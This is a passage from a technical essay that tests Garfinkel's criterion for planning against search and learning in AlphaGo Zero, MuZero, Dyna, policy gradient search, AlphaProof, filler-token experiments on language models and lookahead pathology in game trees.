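DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero in both of the forms that Garfinkel asked his readers to compare. After 40 days of training, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, always choosing the move with the highest prior probability, reached 3,055.

By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody played that many games, and the formula is unreliable for gaps this wide, but the full program is clearly far stronger. Both used the same weights, so the whole difference came from search.

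AlphaGo Zero's network was a strong player even without search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings of 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol. Both used search. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, so it would be expected to score about 37% of the points in a match between them. These ratings support Garfinkel's concession that a version without search might play as well as a person.

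Old chess programs are an earlier example, and they use no neural network. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) points out that they could play at a much higher level on modern hardware. Their instructions would be unchanged and they would have learned nothing, but they would examine more positions before each move.

### MuZero in Go and in Atari games

AlphaGo Zero is given the rules of Go, so its search can compute the position after each move exactly. MuZero has to learn to predict the results of its actions. One part of its network turns observations into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. A third predicts a prior and a value from an internal state. The search works as before, except that it uses this learned model for every step past the present. Errors in the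 model could therefore accumulate, and a longer search might rely on increasingly bad predictions.

In Go, MuZero's strength kept rising with more search time. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, then gave the finished program up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long. It continued to match AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

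The same test covered 57 Atari video games, for which MuZero had been trained with 50 simulations per decision. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and then fell slightly in much longer searches. MuZero did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to acting on the network's initial output.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model might be less accurate in Atari games than in Go, which would make long searches less useful. They also suggested that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of search. The network is trained to predict the search's choices, so the choices it favours before any search move closer to those the search would recommend. If they get close enough, searching improves them very little.

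In an easy game, a larger search budget may not improve play. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested MuZero in five games and counted its performance at 400 simulations as 100%. In Go and Gomoku, a game of five in a row, MuZero played better with more simulations. In Pong, its score was the same at every budget because it already achieved the best possible result.

### Replacing search with training

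Garfinkel thought a feedforward network would need a huge number of layers to plan even in the loose sense. Another commenter in the same thread answered, "Search doesn't buy you that much, remember." The commenter argued that programs like AlphaZero and MuZero get much of the benefit of search from relatively few simulations, and that a network without search can reach the same strength with a reasonable amount of further training.

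Even when search helps a great deal, much of the benefit can come from the early simulations. Suppose a program gains the same number of Elo points every time its budget doubles. Going from 1 simulation to 1,024 takes ten doublings. The program makes half of its total gain in the first five, which take it to 32 simulations, or about 3% of the full budget. The other half takes the remaining 992 simulations. Most simulations therefore add very little, although the program keeps getting stronger as its budget grows. Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero, which is a large gain however it is spread across the simulations.

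The claim about training rests on an experiment in Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He varied the computation used in training, then tested the programs with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which later analyzed his data, explains that every program had trained with trees of 64 positions. Any difference between a trained program's results with small and large trees therefore came only from the search at test time.

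Jones found a steady exchange rate. At a given playing strength, ten times as much training computation replaced about 15 times as much search. If *C* is the training computation and *b* is the search budget, strength stays roughly the same as long as

*b* × *C*^1.18

stays the same, because 10^1.18 is about 15. Suppose a program needs a tree of 225 positions to reach some level of play. With ten times the training, it would need 15 positions. With 100 times the training, it would need just one, so the network's first impression would be as good as the original program's considered choice.

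Whether the extra training saves compute overall depends on how many moves the program will play, because training happens once but search happens at every move. Suppose the original training used *K* times as much compute as one full search. Increasing training tenfold uses as much extra compute as 9*K* searches, and then saves 14/15 of a search on each move. The savings match the extra training after about 9.6*K* moves. If *K* is a million, that is nearly ten million moves, which a popular online program would soon play but a research prototype might never reach.

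Jones measured the rate at which training replaces search on small Hex boards, and it may not hold elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports Jones's result about training, but not the rate at which it replaces search.

The commenter's argument also needs an extra step, because Garfinkel's remark about layers was about what happens inside a network, and Jones measured only how well networks play. Researchers have since looked for signs of lookahead inside chess networks built to play without search.

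### Where search helps at test time

MuZero uses search during training to work out what the network should learn to predict, during training to choose the moves that generate new experience, and after training to choose its moves. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these three uses on and off separately. They tested MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, Go on a 9-by-9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three tasks of controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full program got 100%.

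| What the program used full tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves at test time | 100% |

A network trained with search but tested without it got about nine tenths of the way to the full program's score. Search during the test usually added only a little, but it was crucial in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the program has to swing a two-jointed arm upright.

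Hamrick and colleagues then varied the number of simulations in programs they had already trained, up to 625 per decision. The full program did 7.4 percentage points better than the same program without search. They left Go out of this experiment, so the figure excludes one of the two tasks in which search had mattered most. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban rose slightly with larger budgets, but the median score across all the tasks was 4.7 points lower at 625 simulations than at the normal budget.

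The researchers also tested whether an inaccurate model limits the benefit of search. They let the program search with each task's real simulator instead of the model it had learned, and the typical gain over the normal program was still only about 2 percentage points. But in Ms. Pac-Man, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. Part of that gain is unfair because the simulator reveals information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Model errors therefore seem to matter a lot in some games, but they can't be the main reason search adds so little elsewhere. In many of these tasks, the choice the trained program would make without searching is probably hard to improve on.

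### Whether a budget exists and what it gains

A program's instructions determine whether it has a search budget. The gain from a larger budget depends on the task, the accuracy of the program's model and how well its network has trained. The commenter's reply concerned the size of the gain, but Garfinkel's criterion requires only some gain. AlphaGo Zero with search would have met the criterion even if search had added 20 Elo points instead of 2,130, and its network without search would not have met it.

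The size of the improvement still matters to anyone using the criterion as a test. MuZero's average decision quality, *q*(*b*), rises with the search budget in Go but not in Pong. It therefore plans only in Go in the strict sense, although it runs the same kind of search in both games. In Carlsmith's loose sense, it plans in both as long as its choices depend on the simulations.

Extra training, like an easy game, can remove the benefit of search. Suppose a program gains from search on a small Hex board, and its developers keep training it until it plays perfectly without searching. From then on *q*(*b*) is flat, so the program no longer plans at that task in the strict sense, even though it still searches before every move. Researchers testing whether a program can plan should therefore use problems that it doesn't already solve without searching. A harder opponent won't help if the program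 already plays perfectly, but a larger board might.

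## What counts as further learning

AlphaGo Zero clearly improves its decisions without further learning. While it searches, it plays no real games and its weights stay the same, and it can delete the search tree once it has moved. Other programs do only some of these things, so whether they plan in the strict sense depends on what "without further learning" rules out. It could mean any of the following:

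- *No new real experience.* The system observes nothing more of the world, though it may simulate as much as it likes.
- *No weight changes.* The numbers that training set stay as they were.
- *No lasting change.* After acting, the system is exactly as it was before it started to think.

Garfinkel did not choose between these. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he wrote about improving without learning from real experiences. But he also said that feedforward networks get better only if their weights change, and that the weights change only through learning. This overlooks weight changes that come from simulation.

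### Dyna and planning in the background

Garfinkel based his picture of planning loosely on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Its chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. Planning uses simulated experience where learning uses real experience, but both can adjust the policy by the same rule.

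Their definition covers both decision-time planning, such as AlphaGo's search before a move, and background planning, which improves a stored policy before the system needs it. Hamrick and colleagues give Sutton's 1990 algorithm Dyna as a classic example of background planning.

Dyna stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. It also keeps a model. In the simplest version, this is a record of what happened the last time it took each action in each state. Dyna then repeats these steps:

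1. Observe the current state *s* and choose an action *a*, usually the one with the highest value but occasionally a random one.
2. Take the action, and observe the reward *r* and the next state *s*′.
3. Move *Q*(*s*, *a*) some of the way towards *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). This is the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1.
4. Record *r* and *s*′ in the model.
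5. Pick at random a state and an action already tried there, look up the recorded result, and adjust the stored value as in step 3. Do this *n* times.

Suppose rooms 1, 2 and 3 form a corridor that ends at a goal, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. All values start at 0, γ is 0.95, and each adjustment moves a value all the way to its target. The first walk changes only the value of the last move, from room 3, which becomes 1. Without step 5, a second walk would raise the value of the move from room 2 to 0.95, and a third would raise the value of the move from room 1 to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. With step 5, Dyna can compute both values from its record of the first walk.

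Sutton and Barto tested this in a maze with 47 positions. Without simulated steps, the program took about 25 trips to find a route close to the shortest. With 5 simulated steps for each real one, it took about five trips, and with 50 it took three. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, reports that Dyna needed 62,000 real steps to solve another maze, while the same kind of learning without simulation needed 531,000, although Dyna used about six times as much computation.

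Dyna's simulated steps improve its policy without new real experience, but they make lasting changes to its stored values, which play the same role as a network's weights.

### AlphaGo and Dactyl

Under Sutton and Barto's definition, training the robot hand Dactyl is planning because it uses a simulator to produce a policy. Garfinkel thought people call it learning instead because the simulator seems external to the hand, but the simulator's location can't matter much. Moving the computer that runs it into the robot's base wouldn't change the calculations.

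The timing of the simulations better explains the contrast between AlphaGo and Dactyl. AlphaGo simulates after it has seen the position, and every simulation starts from there. Dactyl's simulated practice came before the hand picked up a real cube, so its policy had to cover whatever situations might arise later. If the engineers instead ran the training program before each real attempt, starting from the cube's actual position, the hand would improve a particular decision by simulation, much as AlphaGo does, although its weights would change.

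### Tree search as temporary learning

Even in ordinary tree search, each simulation updates the stored visit counts and averages that guide the next one. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, treated this as reinforcement learning with a temporary memory. They defined planning as an agent improving its policy "without further interaction with its environment", which is close to what Garfinkel wrote 13 years later.

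Their design, Dyna-2, estimates the value of a move by adding two parts:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*) · θ + φ̄(*s*, *a*) · θ̄.

Here φ and φ̄ list features of the position after the move, such as small patterns of stones in Go. The permanent memory θ holds a weight for each feature in φ, and the program adjusts these weights slowly from real experience. The transient memory θ̄ holds a weight for each feature in φ̄. The program adjusts θ̄ before each move by simulating games from the current position, and clears it at the start of every new game.

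For example, Go players normally consider the empty triangle a bad shape, so the permanent memory might give it −0.2. In a position where the shape is good, the simulated games might add +0.5 in the transient memory, for a total of +0.3. In the next game, the program starts from −0.2 again.

Monte Carlo tree search is a special case of this design. It has no permanent memory, and the transient memory has a separate entry for each move in each position instead of a weight for each pattern. After the *n*th simulation through a move, which ends with the result *z*, the program changes the entry by

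θ̄ ← θ̄ + (*z* − θ̄) / *n*,

which keeps a running average. In the earlier chess example, this rule takes the entry for the queen's capture from 0 to 0.4, and then to 0.4 + (−0.8 − 0.4)/2 = −0.2.

This is a problem for defining learning as a change in weights. If θ̄ has one number per position and move, people call it a search tree and say the program is searching, but if it has one number per pattern, they call the numbers weights and could say the program is learning. The program does the same kind of thing in both cases, with similar success. Silver and colleagues found that on a 9-by-9 Go board, pattern weights in the transient memory alone did slightly better than tree search against GnuGo, a standard opponent. The same patterns in the permanent memory alone won 5% of games, and using both memories worked best.

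Fixed weights don't rule out learning either. If a language model plays ten games against an opponent, writes notes on how it lost each one, and reads the notes before the eleventh, it has learned from experience.

### Training a network before each move

Some planners use simulation to change a neural network before they move. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes one for the board game Hex. The program starts each game with a copy of a trained policy network and uses the copy to choose moves in simulated games. After each simulation, it adjusts the copy to make the simulated moves more likely in the next simulation if they led to a good position, and less likely if they led to a bad one. It then plays the move that most often came first in the simulations, as in tree search. To save computation, it changes only the part of the network that produces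 the move probabilities.

A simpler program ran the same simulations without changing the network's weights, so comparing the two shows what the weight changes contribute. The comparison used six trained networks and 800 simulations per move.

| Method | Average gain over the network without search |
|---|---|
| Simulation with fixed weights | 204 Elo |
| Policy gradient search | 269 Elo |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 292 Elo |

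The program with fixed weights therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from policy gradient search. Changing the weights added about 65 Elo points and seems to matter more in longer searches. When Anthony and colleagues varied the budget from 200 to 1,600 simulations, policy gradient search and tree search both gained much more from the extra simulations than the program with fixed weights did.

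Tree search still did slightly better in Hex, where a search reaches the same positions many times. It works poorly when there are too many possibilities to visit any of them twice. In Hanabi, for example, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, searching two moves ahead for both players would mean considering about 20²⁰ combinations.

*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search tree with further training. For each search, the program starts from its original weights, trains on simulated play from the current situation, and then compares the new policy with the old one in 10,000 simulated games. If the new policy is better by a set margin, the program uses it for its next move or moves. In a harder version of Hanabi with fewer hints, the network alone got a perfect score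 in 17.5% of games, the best earlier search method in 26.9%, and the new method in 31.0%.

The same team also compared decision-time training with ordinary training in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They started with a weak network that scored 1,880 and allowed both methods 800,000 further steps of play. Ordinary training raised the score only to 1,920, while decision-time training, which uses the situations that come up during play, raised it to 5,510. At about 1,145 steps per decision, 800,000 steps cover only about 700 decisions. The program would need a similar number of steps for its next game, whereas the small improvement from ordinary training lasts.

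*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes decision-time planning as policy improvement focused on the current state. These programs fit that description literally. They also improve with more computation, use no new real experience, and choose their moves by simulating what would follow. It would be odd to deny that they plan just because they store the results of their simulations in a network instead of a tree.

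### AlphaProof's practice problems

AlphaProof is harder to classify because much of its extra work is on problems other than the one it was given. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result.

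Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, explain that AlphaProof first trains on millions of problems. For each of the hardest problems, it then generates millions of variants and trains on those too before solving the original. A variant of a problem about all whole numbers, for example, might concern only the even ones.

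Whether AlphaProof gains new real experience here depends on whether the proof checker counts as part of the system. If the checker is separate, AlphaProof is trying things and learning from the feedback. If it is part of the system, AlphaProof is only working out what follows from rules it already has, as a chess program does when it applies the rules to an imagined move. The second description seems better, because enough calculation could have established anything the checker reports.

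But AlphaProof's training on variants is more like a student's practice than a chess player's lookahead. The chess player predicts how Black would reply to a possible move, whereas the student works through similar exercises to get better at a kind of problem before returning to a hard one. AlphaProof's training resembles this practice even though it happens while the original problem is still unsolved. It is also like background planning, but for a very narrow range of problems. The strict sense of planning requires improvement through simulating the outcomes of possible actions, so AlphaProof's gain from the variants fits it less well than a Hex program's gain from simulating its own next moves.

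### Teaching search results to the network

AlphaZero uses the same search to choose moves and to train its network. Anthony and colleagues call this kind of training expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice. The program plays against itself, searches before each move, and saves the share of simulations that went to each candidate move. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards those shares and its value estimates towards the results of the games.

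In the earlier chess example, the search gave three of its six simulations to the knight move, two to the queen's capture and one to the bishop's.

| Move | Network's probability | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes bishop | 60% | 33% |
| Bishop takes pawn | 30% | 17% |
| Knight attacks both rooks | 10% | 50% |

The training procedure measures the mismatch as −Σ *p*(*a*) ln π(*a*), where *p* is the target probability and π is the network's. Here the mismatch is about 1.52, and it would fall to its minimum of about 1.01 if the network matched the targets exactly. As training reduces the mismatch, the network gives the knight move a higher probability before any search. Later searches start from these better probabilities, so they can find stronger moves, which become new targets.

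Small differences in search quality therefore add up. Anthony and colleagues trained three networks for 9-by-9 Hex in this way, each with a different search method, and then had them play without search. The one trained with tree search was strongest, followed by the one trained with policy gradient search and then the one trained with fixed simulations.

During training, the search is decision-time planning for the current move and background planning for later ones. It improves the current move before any weights change. Training the network on the result affects only later moves, so it is no reason to deny that the program planned the current one.

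AlphaZero learns entirely from games against itself. If those games count as simulation, its whole training takes place without real experience. The condition about real experience would then, on its own, classify almost all of that training as planning rather than learning. Garfinkel evidently counted games as experience, because he said a chess system would learn to protect its queen by playing enough of them.

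### Applying the condition to one decision

These examples meet the three conditions in different combinations.

| System | No new real experience | No weight changes | No lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, tree deleted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search, tree saved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dyna's simulated steps | Yes | No | No |
| Policy gradient search | Yes | No | Yes, once the game ends |
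| Fine-tuning before a move, weights restored | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero's training | If self-play counts as simulation | No | No |
| Language model that takes notes on its games | No | Yes | No |

A rule that planning must leave no lasting change would exclude Garfinkel's own example of planning a route for his errands, since he would probably remember the route the next day. A rule that weights must stay fixed would exclude the Hex and Hanabi programs for a reason that has little to do with whether they look ahead. It might also exclude people, since thinking presumably leaves traces in the brain.

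The condition about real experience fits Garfinkel's examples best if it is applied to one decision at a time. Before it acts, a system must be able to improve its answer to the current input using only information it already has. What it does with the results later doesn't affect whether it meets the condition.

The formal version of the strict sense kept the weights *w* fixed while the search budget *b* varied. It now needs to define *w* as the weights when the input *x* arrives, and to count any weight changes that simulation makes after that as part of the computation that produces *d*(*x*, *b*). The feedforward network without search still fails, because nothing in it simulates outcomes or adjusts its weights. Adding a simulator and a training procedure would create a new system, just as adding a tree search would.

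### Changing the value of an outcome

Psychologists use a different test for whether an animal acts on a prediction of its action's outcome. They make the outcome less valuable and see whether the animal changes its behaviour before it can learn from new trials.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a well-known version with rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets, and injected some of the rats with a drug that made them ill, until those rats stopped eating the pellets. Finally, they put the lever back, but pressing it delivered nothing. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others from the start.

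These rats had never pressed the lever and then become ill. A stored value for pressing would therefore still have been high, and would have fallen only as they pressed and got nothing. To press less from the start, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. Adams later found that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing after the pellets had become bad, which suggests that pressing had become a habit.

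This test changes what the animal knows about an outcome without changing its experience of the action. Garfinkel's test changes how long the system can think while its knowledge stays the same, so a system can pass one test and fail the other.

A chess program might count the pieces after each of its possible moves and search no further. In the earlier position, it takes the bishop with the queen. If its owner sets the value of a bishop to zero, it immediately takes the pawn instead. It passes the psychologists' test because it predicts the result of each move and responds to the new value. But it has no further search to run, so extra time doesn't improve its choice.

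The reverse can happen in Go. Suppose the organisers of a match announce that captured stones will count double, and a program's search still relies on a network trained under the old scoring. With more time, the program finds better moves by the old scoring, but it doesn't switch to the moves that are better under the new scoring. It passes Garfinkel's test at ordinary Go and fails the psychologists' test.

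The rat experiment also can't show when any simulation took place. Suppose a rat worked like Dyna. By eating the pellets, it would learn that eating one is now worth −1, while leaving one is worth 0. Its stored value for pressing the lever would stay high until it replayed the memory of a press producing a pellet. The value would then fall to 0.95 × 0 = 0, since the rat's best option with a pellet is now to leave it. If this replay happened in its cage overnight, the rat would press less the next morning without thinking ahead at the lever. An experimenter could look for this by varying the time between the illness and the test.

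An animal could pass the test without simulating anything. It might have stored how much of each outcome usually follows each action, such as 0.9 pellets per lever press. Multiplying that number by the pellet's new value gives an up-to-date value for pressing. Researchers call this kind of stored prediction a successor representation. The value calculated from it adjusts at once when an outcome changes in value, but not when an action starts to lead somewhere else. If the animal separately learned that the chute below the lever now delivered water, its stored prediction would still be 0.9 pellets. Testing both kinds of change therefore gives better evidence that an animal or a program works out the consequences when it chooses.

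## When more thinking is not lookahead, and when lookahead does not help

Garfinkel's criterion requires both a decision that improves with more time and a simulation of what the options would lead to. Many procedures give better answers the longer they run but never simulate anything, and some programs choose worse moves when they look further ahead.

### Anytime algorithms

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) for a procedure that has an answer ready whenever someone stops it. They described its gains with a performance profile, a curve of the answer's expected quality against running time. The function *q*(*b*) in the formal version of Garfinkel's criterion is a performance profile with the search budget in place of time.

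In one of Dean and Boddy's examples, a robot has to identify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end, then push a button that sends it to the right bin. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to identify the object correctly, so its decisions improve with time. It only has to work out what the object is, not predict what would follow from pushing each button. Dean and Boddy also counted game-style search with variable lookahead as an anytime algorithm, along with methods of repeated approximation, which include the averaging rule for the square root of 2. Garfinkel's planner is one of several kinds of anytime algorithm.

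Dean and Boddy wanted profiles to divide a robot's time between problems. If every profile shows diminishing returns, the robot should give each moment to the problem where it gains the most. For example, if another second spent identifying an object would add 3 points of expected payoff and another second spent choosing a route would add 5, the robot should spend the second on the route. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when one system combines several of these procedures. None of this requires knowing whether a gain comes from lookahead or from a closer look at a photograph, so a profile doesn't record the difference.

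### Voting and checking

Majority voting improves answers without any lookahead. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If it makes five attempts and gives the majority answer, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The chance of four is 25.9% and of five is 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time.

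| Attempts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 101 | 98% |

With majority voting, accuracy can rise smoothly as the number of attempts grows, even though the weights stay fixed and nobody supplies new information. But the system is only counting answers, not looking ahead. The improvement also depends on the attempts being independent and right more than half the time. At 40% accuracy, five independent attempts give a correct majority only 32% of the time. If a system makes the same mistake on every attempt, voting can't correct it.

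Voting over many sampled answers can improve accuracy just by removing the noise that sampling added. Suppose a feedforward network gives the right answer a probability of 60%. An answer drawn at random from its output will be wrong 40% of the time, while a vote over many draws will almost always be right. But the user could have found the right answer from a single forward pass by taking the one with the highest probability.

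Best-of-*n* selection replaces the vote with a checker. The system makes *n* attempts, and the checker picks one it judges to be good. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* and the checker is always right, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 65%, and fifty raise it to more than 99%.

A faulty checker limits the gain from more attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts those 100 and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted solution is right 69% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make an accepted solution more likely to be right.

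Best-of-*n* selection involves lookahead if the checker predicts what each candidate action would do. A person who wants to open a combination lock could try numbers on an exact copy and then use the one that worked. This is planning with one step of lookahead, because the copy shows what each number would do to the real lock. White's choice between three chess moves was similar, with Black's best reply as the check. But someone looking for a factor of 1,591 can try numbers until 37 divides it exactly, and this involves no lookahead because the check is arithmetic, not a prediction of what an action would do.

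### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Language models can gain from extra computation that looks even less like planning. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network computes an internal state that it can use at later positions. Adding meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer therefore lets the network do more calculations in parallel. The longest chain of steps stays the same because the extra tokens don't add layers.

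*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and maths benchmarks, though it also shows that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that newer models do benefit. He had them answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right, and 51% when he added the numbers 1 to 300 after each problem in the prompt. Dots and lorem ipsum (dummy text) worked about as well.

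Repeating the problem had a similar effect. On generated arithmetic problems with six to eight numbers, Opus 4.5 produced what amounts to a performance profile:

| Copies of the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% |
| 2 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 58.5% |
| 5 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 60.4% |
| 40 | 59.9% |

Extra text did not always help. On a smaller set of the same arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53% to 68% with ten copies of the problem, but fell to 32% with filler that counted to 100.

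Repeating a prompt may help mainly because of the order in which a model reads, rather than the extra computation. Most language models read in one direction, so when a list comes before a question about it, the model processes the list before it reaches the question. If the prompt is repeated, the model can process the second copy of the list with the question already in context. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, compared seven models on a range of benchmarks. Repeating the prompt gave a significant improvement in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. One small Gemini model's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, which suggests that these gains came from the second reading.

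*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internals of two models with public weights to see what they computed at the filler tokens. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on chains of simple equations. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

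The researchers translated the internal states at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared, but their sum did not.

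To check that the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one problem into another that had a different fact but the same number to add. The first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. So the filler positions contributed to the answer, but they held recalled facts and partial results. These tasks require no predictions about actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether filler could support lookahead in a game.

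### Finding the source of a gain

Voting and filler tokens both meet the behavioural half of the criterion, because answers improve with more computation while the weights stay fixed. Only the other half, that the gain must come from representing the possible outcomes of actions, can exclude them. Some researchers deliberately omit this requirement. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) treat good use of extra thinking time as one of three behavioural marks of planning, along with generalising to new situations and learning from little data, and apply them to networks that solve Sokoban puzzles. Requiring all three is stricter than requiring only improvement with time, but it still doesn't specify where the improvement must come from.

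One way to test whether an improvement comes from lookahead is to corrupt the program's predictions while keeping the amount of computation the same. In the earlier chess example, White moved from a choice worth −5 to one worth +5 by considering Black's replies. If an engineer altered the program to consider replies from an unrelated position, it would have no basis for switching to the knight move. This test doesn't apply to a voting program, because it doesn't predict outcomes.

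If a system's gain disappears under this treatment, the system was relying on its predictions. But false predictions can also worsen the decisions of a program that would have done well without using them, so a fair comparison includes the program's decision without any search.

Spoiling a system's predictions requires access to its internals. If a program uses a known tree search, turning up a setting and measuring the results is enough, because the program's code already shows where its gains come from. For a trained network, someone has to find out whether and how it represents outcomes, so Garfinkel's criterion loses its practical advantage over Carlsmith's definition.

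### Games in which deeper search hurts

Lookahead can also fail to improve decisions, even when the program knows the rules perfectly. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper with minimax makes a program's choices more and more random. Minimax is the procedure White used in the chess example.

Nau's simplest game gives each player two moves in every position. Wherever the choice matters, one move wins and the other loses, so a random choice is right half the time. The program's evaluation is informative, but its errors are independent. Nau calculated results for five evaluations, and with each one the chance of a correct choice approached one half as the search got deeper. In the general version, with *m* correct moves and *n* wrong ones, the chance approaches *m*/(*m* + *n*) for almost every pattern of errors and all but finitely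 many values of *m* and *n*. As the search deepens, the moves become more likely to receive the same score, and when they do, the program has to pick between them at random.

*The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) includes an analysis from 1980 that reached a similar conclusion from a simple model. In the model, every position is a win or a loss for the player to move, and the share of losses, *k*, is the same at every depth. With two moves per position, the player to move loses only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. So *k* = (1 − *k*)², which gives *k* ≈ 0.38.

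Now suppose the evaluation is wrong about 10% of positions at random, and the program looks one turn ahead. A lost position looks won if the evaluation is wrong about either of the two positions that follow, because the player then seems to have a winning move. This happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. A won position looks lost about 7% of the time. Averaged over all positions, the error rate is about 12%, so the program judges positions more accurately without looking ahead. With each further turn, the program has more chances to be misled by errors.

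Beal later found that the model had left out a feature of real games, which is that positions that follow from the same position tend to have similar values. A chess player who is a queen ahead will usually still be winning after a sensible move. The effect is clearest in the extreme case where such sibling positions always have the same value. With the same 10% error rate, a won position then looks lost after one turn of lookahead only if the evaluation errs on both of the positions that follow, which happens 1% of the time. The table continues the calculation.

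| Turns searched | Error rate, siblings unrelated | Error rate, siblings always alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3% |

If sibling positions were always alike, the choice of move would never matter. In real games, similar positions cluster together, but an occasional move changes the result. Beal showed that this clustering is enough for minimax search to help, and for the benefit to grow with depth.

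Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) report in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that later work found the problem most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation that can give only a few different scores. Having fewer possible scores produces more ties, which lead the program in Nau's theorem to guess.

Nau thought that chess and checkers escaped the problem. Thirty years later, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that looking ahead was counterproductive in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 frame. They concluded that such situations are more common than people had thought. *Thinking Too Much* calls the pathology a practical problem in pathfinding,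 where a program searches for a route across a map.

Monte Carlo tree search can also choose worse moves when it searches more, although with enough simulations it converges on the best move. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied artificial games in which they could adjust the chance that a suboptimal move turns a win into a loss. They proved that when every such move loses, a larger search can lead to worse choices even if the evaluation is perfect. The proof requires an exploration constant of at least about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, whereas programs normally use values around 1. With a constant that large, the program spreads its visits almost evenly across moves, regardless of their results. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so averaging over more of these deep positions hides the difference between the moves.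 Their experiments also found the problem in a range of these games, so it is not only a product of the extreme setting in the proof.

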